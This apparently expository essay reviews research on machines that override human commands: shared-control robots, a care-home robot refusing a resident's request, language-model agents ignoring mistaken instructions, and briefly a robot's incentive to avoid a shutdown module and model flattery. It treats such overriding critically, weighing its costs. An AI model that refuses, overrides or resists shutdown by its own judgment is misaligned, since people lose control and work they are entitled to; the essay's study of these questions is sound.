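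In Carey's game, a hard-coded shutdown doesn't reduce performance until the human uses it, whereas neutrality reduces performance whenever a longer run would have been useful. Thorstad's example is therefore a weak objection to the shutdown module itself, but a better one to what the module needs in order to work. The robot must have no incentive to avoid the module, and the loss of performance comes from methods that remove that incentive, such as training the robot to be neutral.

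## What have tests with people shown?

To find out whether overriding people helps in practice, an experiment would have to measure four things:

- how well the person does when the machine carries out her commands as given
- how well she does when the machine may override them
- how often it overrides them
- what happens when its model of her is wrong

The second figure minus the first is the autonomy advantage. It is measured in successful landings or minutes saved because nobody can observe the person's reward parameters. The override rate matters even when two machines perform equally well. Suppose both raise a person's success rate from 80% to 90% on a choice between two options. One overrides 10% of her commands, all of them wrong. The other overrides 30%, correcting 20 wrong commands in every 100 but spoiling 10 good ones. The second machine disobeys her three times as often, and a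 third of its overrides are mistakes.

None of the results below gives all four figures for the same people doing the same task. Most come from research on *shared control*, also called shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot arm, a vehicle or a drone while the machine corrects her input. Each command lasts a fraction of a second, and the machine often mixes its choice with hers instead of replacing it. She sees the effect at once and can resist it, whereas the human in Milli and colleagues' model never reacts to an override.

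### Mixing her command with the robot's guess

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, describe many kinds of assistance with one formula. If $U$ is the position the user's input asks for and $P$ is where the robot predicts it should go, the robot moves to

$$(1-w)\,U + w\,P$$

Here $w$ is the robot's share of control. At $w = 0$ the robot obeys, and at $w = 1$ it uses the person's current input only as a clue to her goal. "Timid" assistance keeps $w$ small even when the robot is confident in its guess, while "aggressive" assistance can make $w$ large even when the robot is unsure.

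Earlier studies had produced conflicting results about how much help people want from a robot. You and Hauser found that users working on a complex simulated task preferred to click on a goal and let the robot do the rest. Kim and colleagues found that users preferred to steer the robot themselves when grasping objects. Dragan and Srinivasa suspected that the preference depended on how hard the task was and whether the robot had guessed the goal correctly. They had eight people guide a robot to grasp an object from a table. The interface tracked each user's body and turned their pose into a position for the robot's arm.

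The user always had to fetch the farther of two objects, so a robot that assumed she wanted the nearer one would tend to guess wrong. A better method compares how much longer her path to each object would be than the direct route. Suppose the objects were 50 cm and 80 cm from her hand at the start. Her hand has since moved 30 cm and is now 40 cm from the near object and 54 cm from the far one. Her path would be 20 cm longer than the direct route to the near object but only 4 cm longer than the direct route to the far one, so she probably wants the far one.

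*Assistive Teleoperation* reports that users preferred aggressive help on very hard tasks and timid help when the robot guessed wrong. On easy tasks, some liked the slight gain in efficiency from aggressive help, while others wanted to stay in control. The second group gave up a little performance to have the robot follow them, as would the person in the earlier calculation who loses $c$ units with each override. A study of eight people can't show how common this preference is, but it suggests that $c$ varies between people and is above zero for some. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, likewise concluded that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and the particular user.

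Their 2012 paper also proves that, apart from some contrived exceptions, the user can get the robot moving again if her input and its prediction cancel out. This doesn't guarantee that she can steer it to the object she wants. A robot with $w = 1$ that always heads for the wrong object satisfies the theorem, because it never stops before it gets there.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell proposed a different approach in 2015. As Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) explain in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it treats the user's goal as the hidden part of a POMDP. The robot knows the possible goals and how a person would steer towards each one, so the set-up is much like Milli and colleagues', with goals in place of reward parameters. The robot looks for an action that does well on average over all the goals, rather than settling on one. If two cups stand side by side, it can start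 to help before it knows which one the user wants. The user's actual goal must still be among those the robot considers.

### A setting for how far the machine may depart

Reddy and colleagues dropped that requirement. Their "copilot" learns from experience how good each action is, using the user's input as an extra clue to what she wants. Part of its reward is fixed in advance, such as a penalty for flying fast or tilting, and part comes from feedback on whether the attempt succeeded. The copilot therefore receives a score, unlike the robot in Milli and colleagues' model.

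A setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 controls how much the copilot tolerates poor commands. It considers an action $a$ acceptable if

$$Q(a) - Q_{\min} \geq (1-\alpha)\,(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min})$$

where $Q(a)$ is its estimate of the action's value, and $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the values of the worst and best actions. It then takes the acceptable action closest to the user's command. Suppose the worst action is worth 0, the best 10 and her command 5. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, anything worth at least 4 is acceptable, so the copilot obeys. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, the minimum is 6 and it overrides her. At $\alpha = 1$ it is blindly obedient, and at $\alpha = 0$ it always takes the action it rates highest.

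In effect, the copilot overrides only when it expects the best action to beat hers by more than $\alpha$ times the full range of values. The robot that knows she minds each override by $c$ units follows the same rule, with $c = \alpha(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min})$. Reddy and colleagues had another reason for staying close to her command. People steer by watching what their own actions do, so their input can get worse if the machine keeps ignoring them. The machine would then lower the quality of the orders it learns from, which can't happen in the 2017 model.

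They first tested the copilot with simulated pilots in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft-landing game. The pilots knew the landing site and the copilot didn't.

| Simulated pilot | Landed, alone | Landed, with copilot | Crashed, alone | Crashed, with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only steers sideways towards the site | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |
| Repeats her last action 85% of the time | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
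| Acts at random 30% of the time | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |

The copilot was better at preventing crashes than at landing. With the second pilot, about half of all flights ended in neither a crash nor a landing. Without pilot input, the copilot crashed in 15.6% of flights and landed at the right site in 2.6%, so it could usually avoid a crash but needed the pilot to indicate where to land.

The best setting depended on the pilot, at about 0.5 for the second and third pilots but 0 for the first, whose commands show which way to go but are disastrous if obeyed. A copilot trained with the wrong kind of pilot was sometimes no help. In a separate comparison, the copilot trained with the sideways-steering pilot landed 46% of that pilot's flights, whereas one trained with the repeating pilot landed none of them. The repeating pilot was easier to help, with 29% to 38% of flights landing whichever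 pilot the copilot had trained with.

Twelve people then played an easier version of the game, with sturdier landing legs. Each flew 30 episodes alone and 30 with the copilot ($\alpha = 0.6$), in varying order. Every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot. They also landed more often than the copilot did by itself, but crashed more often. Participants found the copilot helpful for avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the craft, which slowed its descent.

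The experiment supplies the first two figures on the list, but it doesn't separate cases where the copilot overrode the player from cases where it acted because the player had pressed nothing. In the second case, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 0 and the copilot chose the action. They added a key for players who wanted to order it to do nothing. Some of the gain may therefore have come from moments when there was no order to disobey. Reddy and colleagues report success and crash rates, but not how often the copilot changed a key press.

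In their second experiment, four people tried to land a real drone with and without the copilot. They had 30 seconds per flight to land on a pad with the drone's camera facing a particular object, such as a red chair. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object to face. Because $\alpha$ was 1 whenever someone pressed a key, the copilot carried out every command and flew by itself only in between. People reached the pad consistently with the copilot but rarely without it. They adapted by turning the camera first and then leaving the flying to the copilot. Reddy and colleagues call the evidence from four people mainly anecdotal, but it shows that a machine can improve the result a great deal without overriding any orders, if the person can leave part of the job to it.

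### When she wants something the robot doesn't know about

Dragan and Srinivasa's users wanted less help when the robot chose the wrong object. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, studied a harder case, in which the right goal isn't among the robot's options. An operator steered a simulated robot arm with the keyboard. The robot's only options were a green goal and a purple one, but the operator was trying to reach a red goal or pour out a cup.

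A robot that compares only the goals it knows can become very sure of the wrong one. Suppose a person's movements have a probability of 0.001 if she wants the green goal and 0.00001 if she wants the purple one. Neither goal explains her movements well, but they are a hundred times more likely under green, so the robot is 99% sure of green. In the case study, the robot's belief in one known goal quickly rose to 1. If the researchers had let that belief decide who was in control, the participant would have had no control.

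The baseline was a less extreme method, which gives the robot more control as it gets closer to the goal it predicts. If help starts 40 cm from a goal and the operator passes within 10 cm, the robot has three quarters of the control. The operator's route to the red goal passed near the green one, so the robot took over there and moved towards green while she fought it. The same thing happened when she tried to pour.

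Zurek and colleagues replaced this rule with the confidence measure from Bobu and colleagues' earlier work on missing features. The robot calculates how far she has gone out of her way for each known goal. If even the most likely goal explains her movements poorly, its confidence is low. With confidence $\kappa$, the operator's share of control is

$$\min(1,\,1/\kappa)$$

When the robot's confidence is 4, the person has a quarter of the control, and when it is 1 or below, she has all of it. When she headed for the red goal, the robot's confidence stayed low enough for her to keep full control. The robot then asked for demonstrations, learned the new goal or skill, and helped her with it on later attempts.

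The operator in this case study was an expert, so a poor fit meant that the robot's model lacked the operator's goal. A beginner who steers badly towards the green goal could produce a similarly poor fit, and the robot would withdraw its help from someone who needs it. Zurek and colleagues therefore ran a user study with non-experts. They measured how far the arm strayed from the intended path, how smoothly it moved, and how much effort people made compared with direct control. Their method outperformed earlier ones when the model lacked the person's goal and still did well when the model included it.

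This makes the robot obey by default when its model doesn't fit, as in Milli and colleagues' burn-in test, but this robot starts helping again as soon as it can explain what she is doing.

### How people feel about being overridden

Recent studies show that performance can improve while people's sense of control weakens. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people used a robot arm to grasp objects with different amounts of help. The more the robot pursued the goal by itself, the weaker their *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the one who makes things happen. Success rates and completion times don't measure this loss.

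*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) compares direct control with two kinds of assistance in a simulated navigation task. Ratings of usefulness, control, ease and safety all differed significantly between the methods. One kind of assistance, HO+APF, led to about as many collisions as direct control, but people felt much less safe with it and described its help as "too present" and "too aggressive".

All participants said that the other method, RT-V2, gave a suitable level of help. It helps little in open space and more when the robot is about to hit an obstacle or reach the goal it has predicted. But participants noticed that it sometimes overrode their commands, and 2.7% of runs ended unfinished as a result. This is one of the few results that tie overriding directly to failure. The figure counts only the overrides that ruined a run, so it doesn't give the override rate. Strong assistance near the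 predicted goal is also what went wrong in Zurek and colleagues' baseline.

However, people don't always want more control. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) reports that users of a partly autonomous robot called Lio seemed relaxed and stepped in only when they had to. Many talked to it, saying things like "Bravo Lio" and "No no no", and by the end they all felt confident about their own safety and the robot's. An exploratory study with wheelchair users also found strong engagement. It probably helped that people could see what the robot was doing and step in to correct it.

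Being able to see what the robot is trying to do may matter as much as how much control it takes. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people used several interfaces for a shelving task and a sorting task, then chose a favourite for each. Two of the interfaces gave no feedback about the robot's intentions:

| Favourite interface | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control, no feedback | 4% | 8% |
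| Assistance, no feedback | 8% | 4% |
| An interface with visual or auditory feedback | 88% | 88% |

With 25 people, 4% is one person. Across both tasks, direct control and unexplained assistance got three votes each. The comparison isn't quite fair, because several interfaces gave feedback, so people who liked feedback had more to choose from. But very few people preferred direct control when they could have help and also see what the robot was trying to do.

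Mirsky cites work by Vered and colleagues in which operators trusted a system more and performed better when they could request information as needed than when the system explained itself in a fixed order. She also warns that overrides that contradict people's intuition may reduce their trust even if the overrides turn out well. That would be a problem for a machine whose best overrides correct mistakes people don't know they are making.

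### A care-home robot that refuses

A joystick command lasts only a moment, and people can correct a bad override just as quickly. Refusing a spoken request is more like refusing the orders in Milli and colleagues' model, but there is much less evidence about it. The 2023 roboethics challenge at ICRA, a robotics conference, concerned a service robot in an elderly care home that might receive ethically difficult requests. Paster, Rogers and colleagues entered a proposal based on Mirsky's five-step process, *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (2023).

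In the example, a resident named Mohammed has respiratory problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax by fetching his bag from another room. The robot suggests gum that is already in his room. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants a cigarette, refuses, and offers meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

The conclusion depends on the robot's list of ways people relax. The list contains gum, meditation and smoking, and only smoking would explain why Mohammed wants the bag. Paster and colleagues point out that the bag might also hold a phone he wants to use. Suppose the robot initially considered gum, a cigarette and a phone equally likely. Mohammed would turn down the gum and insist on the bag whether he wanted a cigarette or the phone, so the robot should then be only 50% sure that he wants to smoke. The robot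 has the same problem as the car with no feature for passengers. It would do better to ask what he wants from the bag than to refuse to fetch it.

They also acknowledge that Mohammed may simply value smoking more than his health. In that case he and the robot don't share a goal, so Milli and colleagues' assumption of a shared reward fails. Even a correct refusal could worsen his depression if it is badly phrased, and explaining it could reveal another resident's private information. Paster and colleagues quote a rule from Murphy and Woods that a robot should respond to people "as appropriate for their roles". Under that rule, a car might respond differently to a child than to its owner.

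The entry contains no experimental results. Paster and colleagues propose a simulation to check whether the robot makes the right choice, and a video game in which one participant plays the resident and another plays the robot. They would measure how long the two take to resolve a request and how satisfied the resident is. They also suggest acting out the scene in person, followed by a questionnaire. These tests would show how people react to a refusal, but to learn whether refusing leaves residents better off, researchers would also need to compare this robot with one that always fetches the bag.

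### Language models and mistaken instructions

Software agents built on language models also take orders in words, and they can act on a mistaken order before anyone notices. The experiments described earlier cover only parts of this problem. Overman and Bayati tested when a model asks for approval. Schlatter and colleagues tested whether models comply with an order to shut down, but that order wasn't mistaken.

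Mirsky also describes a version of ChatGPT that agreed with users too readily. She considers OpenAI's efforts to correct this a mild form of disobedience, because the model has to disregard a user's implied wish for agreement. OpenAI now tests its models for such flattery. These tests can show whether a model contradicts a user who is wrong, but deciding whether to follow a user's instruction is a different problem, because refusing a correct instruction loses the benefit of following it.

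A useful experiment would therefore report how often the agent overrides mistaken instructions and how often it overrides correct ones. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 instructions are mistaken, and that an agent overrides 90% of the mistaken ones and 5% of the correct ones. It prevents 45 mistakes but spoils about 48 good instructions, so if both kinds of error are equally bad, its users would be slightly better off with an agent that always obeys. If carrying out a mistaken instruction does ten times as much harm as spoiling a good one, perhaps because it deletes files nobody can recover, the same agent does much less harm than one that always obeys. An experiment that gave the agent only mistaken instructions could not measure how often it overrides correct ones.
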